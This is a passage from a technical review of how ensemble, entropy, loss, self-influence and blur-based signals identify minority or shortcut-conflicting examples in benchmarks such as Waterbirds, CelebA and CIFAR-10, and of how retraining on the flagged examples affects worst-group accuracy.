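Conflicting images had the higher average uncertainty all four times, so the effect is not confined to colour. How many of them a cut-off would find depends both on the difference in averages and on how much uncertainty varies within each group. Suppose both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, 5% of the images conflict, and the cut-off flags the most uncertain 10% of all images. A difference of 0.15 between the averages would then give a recall of about 53% if the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 21% if it is 0.3. Under the same assumptions, the CIFAR-10 result corresponds to averages about 1.1 standard deviations apart.

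Stone and colleagues also looked for where in the network the difference arises. AlexNet has convolutional layers, which detect visual features, followed by classification layers, which combine the features into a prediction. The researchers averaged the uncertainty of the last convolutional layer's output features and found no difference between conflicting and aligned images. Then, using the version with the corner square, they measured how closely the region that activated each convolutional filter overlapped the square. If detecting the shortcut caused the uncertainty, the filters that responded to the square should have varied more between weight samples. The correlations between overlap and variation in the five layers were −0.01, −0.03, 0.13, −0.07 and 0.17, so overlap explained at most about 3% of the variance in any layer.

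The sampled networks apparently detected the square and the letter about equally consistently, but differed in how much weight they gave each. This matches the two-cue model, in which the classifier registers both cues and the uncertainty comes from combining them. This is also why the training method in the 2023 paper adjusts only the classification layers. However, the evidence comes from one architecture and easily recognised letters. If the core feature were hard to extract, such as a small bird in a forest, the sampled networks could also differ in the convolutional layers.

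### Missing cues and misleading cues

The two experiments with sampled weights included conflicting images in training. Wimmer and colleagues included none, so their results bear less directly on finding minority examples. They grouped handwritten digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and coloured the images of the first class red, the second green and the third blue. In another version, they coloured only one pixel in the top left corner. They added the colour cue to 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training images and left the rest black and white.

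In one experiment, ensembles of three small networks classified black-and-white zeros, a digit absent from training. With three classes, mutual information can reach $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits, when each member is certain of a different class. When at least 95% of the training images had been coloured, mutual information came close to this maximum and expected entropy was near zero. Ensembles trained without a shortcut gave a wide range of values, and their members rarely disagreed completely. These comparisons cover only the least confident fifth of predictions.

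A network that relies on colour has learned little about how to classify colourless images. Its answers on them may depend largely on its random starting weights, which differ between ensemble members, as in Young's linear ensembles. A red 5, however, has a familiar colour that indicates the class of 1 to 3, and a familiar shape that indicates the class of 4 to 6. If all three members follow the colour, they will all give the same wrong answer, even if they disagree strongly about a colourless zero.

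Wimmer and colleagues also tested the ensembles on black-and-white images of the digits they had been trained on, which is closer to the minority problem. Disagreement was generally weaker than on zeros, presumably because the members had learned something about the shapes, but it stayed high when every training image had been coloured. Accuracy on the black-and-white images was 97% without a shortcut, 95% when half of the training images were coloured, 67% when 95% were, and 41% when all were, against about 33% for guessing. Disagreement was therefore greatest for the ensembles that had learned least about the digits. That helps to detect reliance on a shortcut, but these test images still had no cue that pointed to the wrong class.

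The single pixel gave a less stable result. When it was present in every training image, the ensemble members disagreed about zeros early in training but increasingly agreed later. A zero belongs to none of the three classes, so any class they agreed on was wrong. The same ensemble could therefore flag an unfamiliar image at one point in training and miss it a few passes later. When the ensemble was increased to five members, they still disagreed strongly for full-image colour, and disagreed less strongly for the pixel.

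*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis by Hidayat (2026), tests misleading cues directly but measures accuracy, not uncertainty. Hidayat placed black digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone determined the label during training. With few backgrounds per digit, the shortcut is easy to memorise. For the test, Hidayat reassigned the same backgrounds to different digits. The table gives accuracy on these test images for a small network trained with squared error or with cross-entropy, the usual loss. The cross-entropy figures are calculated from the gaps Hidayat reports between the two losses.

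| Backgrounds per digit | Loss | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Squared error | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | Squared error | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 8 | Cross-entropy | 38.2% | 37.3% |

Averaging can improve accuracy only if the members make different predictions, so the 17-point gain with eight backgrounds is indirect evidence that they disagreed. In the same setting, the share of predictions that followed the background fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for eight networks. With the fewest backgrounds, nearly all predictions followed the background and averaging made no real difference. This is consistent with the members making the same confident mistakes, in which case their predictive entropy would also be low. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network already scored above 91%, so averaging had little room to improve accuracy.

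Theory predicts such a middle range, in which the classifier uses both cues. In Hidayat's experiments, its position also depended on choices unrelated to the data. With eight backgrounds, switching to cross-entropy removed the benefit of averaging. In the same setting, a single network with about three times as many weights scored 13.0%, against 71.3% for the small one. Someone with an unfamiliar data set would not know in advance which side of the range their ensemble was on.

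### Certainty about five minority points

Oh and colleagues constructed an example in which a network with sampled weights is certain about the minority. Each data point has two features, which indicate the same class in 1,000 majority points and different classes in five minority points. They divided the core feature by ten before training, which makes it slower to learn, and gave each training point a random label with probability 20%. Even if half of those labels were right by chance, about 100 points would have wrong labels, 20 times the number of minority points. *Just Train Twice*, which selects the training points that a model misclassifies, learned a boundary that ignored the majority.

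Their own identification model uses mean absolute error instead of the standard loss. This error is $2-2p$, where $p is the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. They add a confidence penalty, $-\lambda$ times the entropy, so that training favours less certain predictions. In plots of the two-dimensional data, the model with the penalty was uncertain about the minority points and flagged them, while a version without it was certain about them and missed them. The comparison is visual, with no count of points found or missed.

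Certainty is likely because the network is trained with the mean absolute error. Let $p$ be the probability the network assigns to the recorded label. One training step raises the network's score for that label in proportion to $2p(1-p)$ under the mean absolute error and to $1-p$ under cross-entropy. For a point that the network gets badly wrong, with $p = 0.01$, these are 0.02 and 0.99. Training with the mean absolute error therefore does little to correct a confident mistake. This keeps the network from memorising wrong labels, but it also means that training does little to correct its predictions for the five minority points.

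It is harder to explain how the penalty solved the problem. With it, the push on the score becomes

$$p(1-p)\,(2-\lambda s).$$

Oh and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.001 for this experiment. With that value, the penalty would cancel the loss only at a score of 2,000, where the probability is already indistinguishable from 1. At any ordinary score it changes the push by well under one percent, so by these formulas the two models should have behaved almost identically. Either the code scales the two terms differently from the formulas, or something else, perhaps chance in a single run, caused part of the difference between the plots. The penalty had more influence on Waterbirds, where they used a coefficient of 0.3 and the penalty would cancel the loss at a score of 6.7.

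Whatever made one model succeed, the other's failure shows that sampling the network's weights did not by itself make it uncertain about points whose features conflicted.

### A group that is absent

Some of the evidence cited for finding underrepresented groups concerns groups with no training examples. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung et al., 2020) trained a model to estimate age from photographs of 26,375 male actors, then tested it on 10,918 new male faces and as many female ones. Epistemic uncertainty was on average 168% higher on the female faces than on the training data, and 14% higher on the new male faces.

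The model was about 2.4 times as uncertain about female faces as about new male ones, but its average error was only 15% larger (11.8 years against 10.2). Its uncertainty reflected how unfamiliar the faces were much more than how badly it did on them. In a second test, the researchers left people between 30 and 40 out of the training data. Uncertainty rose by 27% on the missing ages and by 2% on new faces of the ages included. The rise on the missing ages was smaller than on female faces, which makes sense because a 35-year-old's face resembles the faces of 29- and 41-year-olds that the model had seen.

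This model uses a network to extract features and applies Bayesian linear regression to them, and its formula shows why an absent group differs from a rare one. Suppose that female faces had one feature of their own, independent of all the others and of unit size. After training on $k$ female faces, the variance of that feature's weight would be

$$\frac{1}{1/\alpha + k/\sigma^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the variance before training and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the ages. If both equal 1, the variance is 1 with no female faces, one half with a single face, and 1/57 with 56 faces, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set. With noisier data it would fall more slowly. Still, a few dozen examples can remove most of the uncertainty that makes an absent group conspicuous, and a minority group in a biased training set usually has at least that many.

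The result also depends on the training procedure. Thakur and colleagues train the features together with several auxiliary predictors, and penalise the predictors for responding in the same way to changes in the input. This encourages predictions to diverge where there are no data. They compared the procedure with other methods on six small regression tasks about yachts, concrete and housing, after removing the middle range of one input from each training set. A model of the same kind with conventional training was less uncertain inside the gap than outside it on four of the six tasks. The model trained with their procedure and an ordinary ensemble were each more uncertain inside the gap on five. Higher uncertainty is therefore not guaranteed even for a group that is missing entirely from the training data.

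### What a planted shortcut can establish

The experiments of Stone and colleagues provide good evidence that conflicting cues can raise uncertainty. When researchers choose at random which photographs to turn grey, those whose colour conflicts with their class are on average as sharp, as typical of their class and as accurately labelled as the aligned ones. If the conflicting photographs are then overrepresented fourfold among the most uncertain images, the conflict must be the cause. Researchers cannot make the same inference about natural minority groups, because their images may also be darker, more cluttered or more often mislabelled, and any of these could raise uncertainty.

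Experiments with planted shortcuts provide much poorer evidence about how large the effect will be elsewhere. The researcher chooses how strong the shortcut is, how common the conflicting examples are and how easy the core feature is to learn. Hidayat's experiments show that changing the shortcut's strength can take an ensemble from no useful disagreement to a great deal. Planted cues also tend to be simple. An image is either grey or not, and a square is either in the corner or not, while a natural background can be partly hidden or show both land and water. The lift of 4 on CIFAR-10 was measured for one combination of these choices, with a network that recognised most conflicting images correctly.

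## How many minority examples the signal finds

Waterbirds and CelebA have a group label for every image. Researchers can hide these labels from a detection method, let it flag images, and then use the labels to count how many flagged images belong to a minority group. This count measures the size of the effect on standard benchmarks, which the planted shortcuts could not do. Few papers report it, however, because most are about the accuracy of the classifier trained afterwards.

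### Selecting images by entropy

The main test of predictive entropy is the method of Oh and colleagues, which they call END, for "entropy-based debiasing". On Waterbirds, its selection procedure has five steps:

1. Train a 50-layer image network, which has already learned from a large photo collection, for 50 passes through the data. The loss is the absolute error with the confidence penalty, and every update adds Langevin noise.
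2. Save the weights every five passes, which gives up to ten snapshots.
3. Run each training image through the snapshots, average their outputs, convert the average to class probabilities and compute the entropy.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves over the positive numbers, to the entropies of all the training images.
5. Flag every image whose entropy lies in the top fraction $\tau$ of the fitted curve.

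The fit uses only the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the entropies, which give the curve a shape of $m^2/v$ and a scale of $v/m$. The cut-off comes from this curve rather than from ranking the images, so the method does not flag a fixed share of the data. If the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3 bits, the top 5% of the fitted curve begins at 0.90 bits and the top 1% begins at 1.38 bits. A two-class prediction can have at most 1 bit of entropy, so the 1% cut-off would flag nothing.

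Oh and colleagues justify using the Gamma distribution on the grounds that it is a common assumption for the variance of a normal distribution. But the entropy of class probabilities is not such a variance, and it has an upper limit, which the Gamma distribution lacks. It seems best to treat $\tau$ as a setting to tune rather than a literal probability.

The procedure also extends to models that predict a number, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The entropy is then that of a normal distribution with the same variance as the snapshots' predictions. This entropy rises with the variance, so for regression, END in effect ranks examples by how much the snapshots disagree.

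On Waterbirds with 30% of the training labels flipped at random, up to 30% of the flagged images belonged to a minority group, which is up to 6 times the minority share of the data (5%). "Up to" suggests a best case, and Oh and colleagues report neither the recall nor the number of flagged images for it. Recall depends heavily on that number. At 30% precision, a list of 48 images (1% of the data) would include about 14 of the 240 minority images, a recall of 6%, while a list of 462 images would include about 139, a recall of 58%.

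A lift of 6 is more impressive with that many wrong labels than it would be without them. Suppose a network classifies images only by their background, and we flag every image where its prediction differs from the recorded label. On clean data, this rule would flag all the minority images and no others. With 30% of labels flipped, it would flag the roughly 168 minority images that still have correct labels, along with about 1,366 aligned images that have wrong ones, for a precision of 11% and a lift of 2.2. With 10% of labels flipped, its precision would be 32%, about the same as END's best figure at 30% noise.

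The entropy list also contains mislabeled images. Of every 100 flagged images, 30 belong to the minority, and 9 of those 30 are mislabeled if wrong labels occur in the list at the base rate. A waterbird on land labeled "landbird" supports the shortcut, so only 21 of the 100 are the examples needed for retraining.

Oh and colleagues also plotted the network's internal features in two dimensions. The flagged images and the minority images lay mostly in the middle of the plot, while the mislabelled images were spread across it. When they removed the absolute-error loss and the confidence penalty, the flagged images overlapped with the mislabelled ones. This supports their choice of loss, though they don't report how many flagged images were mislabelled in either case.

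### Counting the members that are wrong

An ensemble can also flag images by how many of its members get the recorded label wrong. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, do this with classifiers that they deliberately leave biased. On CelebA the committee has 40 small classifiers, which all use the same fixed image features. Each trains on its own random subset, with a subset size of 300. If the draws are uniform over the training set, a subset contains two or three blond men on average, so most members learn little about them and misclassify them. If $k$ of the $m$ members classify an image correctly, its weight is

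$$w = \frac{1}{k/m + \alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 0.02$. An image that every member gets wrong has a weight of 50, one that half get right has a weight of 1.9, and one that all get right has a weight of 0.98.

This handles the case that entropy misses, because the weight is highest when all members make the same confident mistake. But wrong labels can raise the count, just as they can raise the loss. A dark-haired man mislabeled "blond" would also have a weight near 50.

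Kim and colleagues chose a committee because single biased classifiers gave unstable results, so a detection figure from one run could be partly due to chance. Among the CelebA images that a single classifier got wrong, the share of blond men changed greatly with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, the share varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on the random starting weights. Classifiers with different starting weights also disagreed about which blond men they got right.

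To compare the committee with a single classifier, they measured "enrichment", the conflicting images' share of the total weight divided by their share of the data. If every weight is 0 or 1, enrichment equals lift. The committee's enrichment on CelebA was clearly higher than the single classifier's, but they show the comparison only in a graph. Enrichment is not comparable with the lift of a list, because every image keeps some weight. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a perfect committee would have an enrichment of about 36, whereas a perfect list of blond men would have a lift of 117.

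Kim and colleagues counted only blond men as conflicting in this comparison, and both maxima use the same definition. Dark-haired women also go against the correlation between gender and hair colour, but they make up 44% of the training images and the classifier classifies them much more accurately.

Training each committee member on a small subset of the data seems to help, though the evidence is weak. Without the later step in which the members also learn from the main classifier, committees trained on subsets led to a worst-group accuracy of 81.3%, against 78.0% when every member saw the whole training set. The standard deviations between runs were 2.3 and 4.3 points. The advice for deep ensembles is the opposite, because resampling the data made their results worse. But the committee has a different aim, and its members are useful because they fail on the minority. The method also used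 some group information, because Kim and colleagues tuned its CelebA settings on validation images they knew to be conflicting.

### Images that only their own labels explain

Another score that uses labels comes from research on finding annotation mistakes. Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training image would rise if the network had trained without that image. Its formula is

$$\nabla\ell^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell ,$$

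where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the image's loss with respect to the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A typical landbird in a forest has low self-influence because thousands of similar images teach the network the same thing. A mislabelled image has high self-influence because little else in the data supports its label.

Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, first applied the score unchanged to biased data sets, and its precision was mostly below 25%. They argue that a conflicting image differs from a mislabelled one because its core feature also appears in many aligned images. A network that has learned something about birds can therefore classify a waterbird on land without having trained on that image. To address this, they stopped training after five passes and used a loss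 that favours easy examples, so that the network would learn little besides the shortcut.

They then used three differently initialised networks and kept only the images that scored among the top 100 in their class under all three. On Waterbirds, 64.3% of the remaining images were conflicting, about 13 times the base rate. With two classes, the list can contain at most 200 images, so its recall at that precision is at most 54%.

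Much of this precision comes from repeating the selection. In a version of CIFAR-10 where the shortcut is a type of image corruption and 1% of the images conflict with it, a single network selected 1,000 images, of which about 249 were conflicting. Keeping only the images that all three networks selected left 267, of which about 182 were conflicting. This removed about a quarter of the correct selections but almost nine tenths of the incorrect ones. A user could apply the same filter to any unstable score, including entropy.

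In one test, the list was as long as the true number of conflicting images, so precision and recall were equal. The changes to the training raised precision from 32% to 92% on coloured digits with 0.5% conflicting images, but lowered it from 63% to 38% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with the same share.

Loss, the committee's count and self-influence all work best when the network has learned only the shortcut, which is when entropy works worst. An identification model that suits those three scores may therefore be a poor choice for entropy, and vice versa.

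### Blurring the image

Kumar's blur test (2026) needs only one fully trained network. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, which removes fine detail but keeps colours and large shapes. The test compares the network's predictions before and after blurring, so it doesn't need labels or a cut-off on a continuous score.

The blur test flagged 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The rates for the two minority groups are almost equal, although one has 184 images and the other 56. Under the simplified theory of early training, entropy should partly pick out the rarer class. The blur test did not do this, and about 255 of its 293 false alarms were landbirds on land, the most common group.

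Kumar attributes the result to memorisation, arguing that a fit specific to one image is more fragile than a rule shared by thousands. But the cause may instead be that the blur removes more of the bird than of the background. A network that had correctly classified a waterbird on land from details of the bird would then have to rely on the land, and its prediction would change. The prediction for an aligned image would stay the same because the bird and the background both indicate the same class.

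The two explanations have different implications for other data. If the shortcut is a fine detail, such as a small hospital marker on an X-ray, a blur might remove it and leave the core feature, so the test could fail. Kumar tried one data set, one width of blur and one training run, which is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Disagreement between two stages of training

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, come closest to a direct comparison of loss and disagreement. They used four rules to select examples from half of each benchmark's validation set, which the network had not trained on. Two rules use labels and pick the examples with the highest loss, either under the final network or under a copy from early in training. The other two need no labels at this stage and pick the examples on which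 the final network's prediction differs most, either from the early copy's prediction or from its own when dropout switches off random units in its last layer.

They measured these differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mutual information is the average of this divergence between each ensemble member's prediction and the members' average prediction, whereas these rules compare two predictions directly.

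The table shows the percentage of selected examples that came from the worst groups. In CivilComments, the toxic-comment task, the worst group is toxic comments that mention a demographic group. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word, and the worst groups are sentence pairs that contain one but are not contradictions.

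| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the pool | 50 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Loss, final network | 45 | 25 | 51 | 4 |
| Loss, early network | 45 | 7 | 37 | 20 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 55 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Disagreement, early and final | 67 | 2 | 24 | 4 |

A loss rule selected the highest share of minority examples on three of the four benchmarks. On Waterbirds, both loss rules did slightly worse than random selection, while 67% of the images selected by comparing the early and final networks were minority examples. That is only 1.3 times the share expected from random selection, but the maximum is 2 times, because half of the validation images conflict with the shortcut. On CelebA, the same comparison selected hardly more blond men than random selection would.

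These figures do not compare the rules on equal terms, because LaBonte and colleagues tried lists of 20, 100 and 500 examples and reported the best length for each rule. Shorter lists tend to be purer. The CelebA pool contained only about 91 blond men, so a list that was 25% blond men had at most 100 images, and its recall was at most about 27%.

They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that two networks disagree more on conflicting examples than on aligned ones. To see why in the two-cue model, suppose training lowers the shortcut weight from 2 to 1.5 and raises the core weight from 1 to 1.5. The score of an aligned picture has size 3 before and after the change, so its prediction stays the same, while the probability of the true class for a conflicting picture rises from 27% to 50%. Disagreement measures changes in either direction, which is an advantage on CivilComments, where accuracy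 on the worst group fell during training.

The proof assumes that the two weights have the same sum in both networks. In practice, scores often grow as training continues. If the weights went from 1 and 0.2 to 4 and 2, the probability of the true class would change by 23 percentage points for an aligned picture and by 19 for a conflicting one, so disagreement would pick out the aligned pictures. This might partly explain the poor result on CelebA, although LaBonte and colleagues did not test it.

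Their results also show that a list with a higher share of worst-group examples is not always more useful. On CivilComments, 51% of the examples with the highest loss came from the worst group, but retraining the last layer on them gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%. A random list gave 80.5%, and the list from comparing early and final networks gave 79.1%. After retraining on the high-loss comments, the network still got more than 99% of them wrong. Many were probably mislabelled, or too unusual for a new last layer to fit. Such a comment still raises the list's precision if it belongs to the worst group, whether or not a classifier can learn from it.

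### What a few group labels add

Some recent methods use a small validation set with group labels instead of entropy or loss. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with validation images of the same class from the minority groups, and gives it more weight if its features are similar. It does this for all images at once by computing the smallest total change in features that would turn the training distribution into the minority one. An image's weight falls exponentially with the amount that giving it more weight would add to this total.

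When weights are scaled to average 1, landbirds on water had a mean weight of 6.3 and waterbirds on land had a mean weight of 10.2. The mean over both minority groups was 7.2, which is also the method's enrichment. On CelebA, blond men had a mean weight of 12.7. Some of the blond men's weight comes from giving the two hair colours equal total weight, which alone would give each blond person a weight of about 3.4.

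Individual weights varied widely around these averages. A quarter of the landbirds on water had weights of 0.34 or less, close to the mean of 0.31 for landbirds on land. The method therefore missed many minority examples, even though it had labelled ones to compare against.

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) reports higher recall for a method that infers group labels, with more than 60% on every data set tested and more than 80% on CelebA. Jo and colleagues list this method among those that need group labels for validation.

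### How the signals compare

The table gives results for methods that produce a list of flagged images. It leaves out the committee and the method of Jo and colleagues because they weight every image instead. The first row comes from the CIFAR-10 colour experiment described earlier.

| Signal | Data | Minority share | Precision | Recall | Lift | Uses labels to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
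| Spread between weight samples (Stone and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, planted colour | 5% | 20% | 40% | 4 | No |
| Predictive entropy (Oh and colleagues) | Waterbirds, 30% wrong labels | 5% | Up to 30% | Not given | Up to 6 | No |
| Change under blur (Kumar) | Waterbirds | 5% | 36.6% | 70.4% | 7.3 | No |
| Self-influence, three networks (Jung and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 5% | 64.3% | At most 54% | 13 | Yes |
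| Loss, final network (LaBonte and colleagues) | CelebA, held out | 0.9% | 25% | At most 27% | About 27 | Yes |
| Disagreement, dropout (LaBonte and colleagues) | CelebA, held out | 0.9% | 13% | Not given | About 14 | No |

The rows differ in too many ways to rank the signals. The entropy figure comes from data with many wrong labels, which would have hurt self-influence badly because it was originally designed to find mislabelled images. The CelebA rows use images that the networks had not trained on, and their lifts can be much larger because blond men are so rare. The lists also differ in length.

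Scoring on Waterbirds may also favour the signals that use labels. LaBonte and colleagues note that some of the data set's labels are incorrect. If an annotator recorded a landbird on land as a waterbird, the image counts as one of the 56 waterbirds on land. Loss and self-influence would tend to flag it, which would be scored as finding a minority image, whereas entropy would probably not flag an ordinary landbird in a forest.

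No published study appears to compare predictive entropy, mutual information and loss as ways of ranking the same images. LaBonte and colleagues did not test entropy or mutual information, and the reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender compares ways of correcting a classifier. A direct comparison could use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen minority image ranks above a randomly chosen majority one. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off or on how rare the minority is.

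Such a comparison would take little compute, because all three scores can be calculated from the stored predictions of one ensemble. It would have to score the images at several points in training, since loss works better when the network has learned only the shortcut and entropy works better once it uses both cues. It would also need runs with and without wrong labels, because the main argument for using entropy instead of loss depends on wrong labels.

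## Retraining on high-uncertainty examples

Researchers usually test an uncertainty signal by giving the uncertain examples more weight, retraining the classifier and comparing worst-group accuracy before and after. If the uncertain examples are minority examples, accuracy on the minority should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons.

Most of the Waterbirds images that Kumar's blur test flagged belonged to the majority groups, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Retraining with the true group labels gave 85.8%. For retraining, Kumar divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and drew equally often from the four sets. Only about half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, but there were so few flagged waterbirds that each was drawn very often. By the published counts, waterbirds on land rose from 1.2% to about 13% of the training draws.

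The same step raised the share of waterbirds, which include the worst group, from 23% to half of all draws. Balancing the two classes without any flags would have raised the share of waterbirds on land to only 2.5%, so most of the extra weight came from the flags. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points on waterbirds on land and by 3.2 points on landbirds on water. Kumar did not train a class-balanced network for comparison, so it is unknown how much of these gains came from the flags.

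Comparing flagged examples with random ones can show how much of a method's gain comes from choosing the right examples and how much from the rest of the procedure. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for a method that doesn't use uncertainty. The method divides each class into images whose features are closer to the average of their own class and images whose features are closer to that of another class. It uses the two groups to estimate what the class average would be without the shortcut, then learns a transformation that moves the features towards that estimate. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% with ordinary training, 74.0% with random groups and 91.1% with the method's own groups, so nearly all of the gain came from finding the right images. The studies of uncertainty described below compare their methods with ordinary training and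 with other methods, but not with random selections of the same size.

### Entropy with clean and noisy labels

END, the method of Oh and colleagues, flags images with high entropy, adds copies of them to the training data, and trains a second network in the ordinary way. It adds 100 copies of each flagged image on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent as Oh and colleagues flipped more of the labels at random. Spread Spurious Attribute uses group labels on part of the data to infer the remaining group labels, then minimises the loss on the worst inferred group.

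| | Clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
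| *Learning from Failure* | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| END | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |

With clean labels, END does about as well as Just Train Twice and clearly worse than Spread Spurious Attribute. Its advantage is robustness to noisy labels. When 30% label noise is added, END loses one point on Waterbirds and about five on CelebA, while the two loss-based methods collapse on CelebA and Just Train Twice also collapses on Waterbirds.

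An accuracy of 2.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which may be because the second network trained mostly on wrong labels. If the first network recognised every bird correctly, its apparent errors would be exactly the mislabelled images, about 1,440 of the 4,795 at 30% noise. *Just Train Twice* adds 50 copies of each error, so the second network would train on about 73,000 wrongly labelled images and 3,400 correctly labelled ones, and would learn to give the opposite answer. Its average accuracy was 10.7%, which fits this explanation. At 10% noise, the same calculation also gives mostly wrong labels, but average accuracy was still 67.0%, so the real errors must have differed from this idealised set.

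If wrong labels are no more common among the images flagged for high entropy than elsewhere, the share of correct labels stays at about 70% however many copies of those images the method adds.

The size of END's lead over *Just Train Twice* is less informative than it looks, because Oh and colleagues took the older methods' settings from earlier papers, which had tuned them on clean labels. Someone who noticed the collapse could have added fewer copies, and with no copies *Just Train Twice* is close to ordinary training, which scored 62.9% at 30% noise. At that noise level, END beats ordinary training by 19 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA, and it beats Spread Spurious Attribute by 7 and 15 points. These gains are still large, and they don't come solely from using a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, since ordinary training with such a loss reached 66.0% on Waterbirds and 52.6%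 on CelebA.

END still needs some group labels. Oh and colleagues chose the final version of every model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set.

They also flipped labels at the same rate in every group. In 2026, Jo and colleagues found that noise concentrated in the minority groups badly hurt a method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, although the method had coped well with evenly spread noise. Concentrated noise could hurt END too. If 30% of minority labels in Waterbirds are wrong and all others are right, 1.5% of the dataset is mislabelled. A flagged list made up of 30% minority examples would then have 9% wrong labels, six times the base rate, and each of those labels would reinforce the shortcut.

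### Which parts of END matter

Oh and colleagues removed the absolute-error loss and the confidence penalty from END's first network, separately and together, at 30% noise. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining.

| First network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 71.6% | 61.1% |
| Absolute error only | 57.0% | 75.7% |
| Confidence penalty only | 45.9% | 61.8% |
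| Both | 81.8% | 77.8% |

On Waterbirds, using either component alone gave lower worst-group accuracy than using neither, and lower than ordinary training without flagging. Retraining on uncertain images can therefore harm the worst group. The version with only the penalty had the highest average accuracy of the four, 93.2%, but the lowest worst-group accuracy. A classifier that relied heavily on the background would show the same pattern.

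On CelebA, by contrast, the absolute error accounts for most of the improvement and the penalty for almost none. This is consistent with the formulas given earlier, which predict that the penalty's coefficient of 0.001 is too small to affect training much. It remains unclear why the two components work only together on Waterbirds.

Oh and colleagues also cite these results as evidence that entropy is a better signal than loss, since every version beat *Just Train Twice* by at least 40 points. But the methods also differ in how they train the first network and, on Waterbirds, in how many copies they add. The ablation does not include a cleaner test, which would keep END's first network and number of copies but select the images by loss.

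### Predicting how strongly drugs bind

Oh and colleagues also tested END on the Davis data set, which has natural measurement noise and contains 30,056 measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Binding depends on both the drug and the protein, but a model can take a shortcut by using only one of them. Oh and colleagues compared END, which for regression relies on disagreement between snapshots, with "hard", a loss-based method that repeats the 500 examples with the highest loss. They grouped the data by drug and by protein and measured the squared error on the worst group.

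| Method | Average error | Worst-group error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.268 | 0.860 (0.14) |
| Highest loss | 0.299 | 1.196 (0.24) |
| END | 0.262 | 0.785 (0.07) |

Repeating the high-loss examples increased both errors, as one would expect if many of them were bad measurements. END's improvement over ordinary training is small compared with the variation across the five trials.

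The groups here also differ from those in Waterbirds. Davis has 30,056 measurements, one for each pairing of its 68 drugs and 442 proteins, so no drug is rarer than another in the full data. The worst group is the drug or protein that is hardest to predict, so the experiment is better evidence about difficult groups than about small ones.

### Weighting the loss by uncertainty

END sorts images into flagged and unflagged. In their 2022 paper, Stone and colleagues gave every image a continuous weight during a single training run:

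$$\hat L(x,y) = L(x,y)\,(1+\sigma)^{\kappa}.$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\sigma$ is the spread of the true class's probability across samples of the model's weights, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly uncertainty affects each example's weight in the loss. The paper gives $\kappa = 1$ as the neutral setting, but the examples all have a weight of 1 only when $\kappa = 0$.

After each round of sampling, the method recomputes $\sigma$ for every training image and uses the new values in the next round of training. The resulting weights are small. With five samples, the printed formula gives a $\sigma$ of at most about 0.22, so even at $\kappa = 8$, the highest value Stone and colleagues plot for their face-detection experiment, the largest weight would be about 5, whereas END adds 100 copies.

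The experiments used the CIFAR-10 images with the planted colour shortcut. The main measure, bias amplification, uses a test set with equal numbers of grey and colour images. For each class, it is the larger of the grey and colour shares among the images the network assigns to that class, minus one half. The score is the average over classes. A score of 0 means that colour does not affect how often the network predicts any class.

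| Method | Bias amplification | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.074 | 88.5% |
| Sampled weights, ordinary loss | 0.060 | 88.1% |
| Sampled weights, weighted loss | 0.035 | 89.2% |
| Method told which images are grey | 0.004 | 92.9% |

The weighted loss roughly halved the score, although more than a third of the reduction came from sampling the weights. A method that used knowledge of the shortcut almost eliminated the bias.

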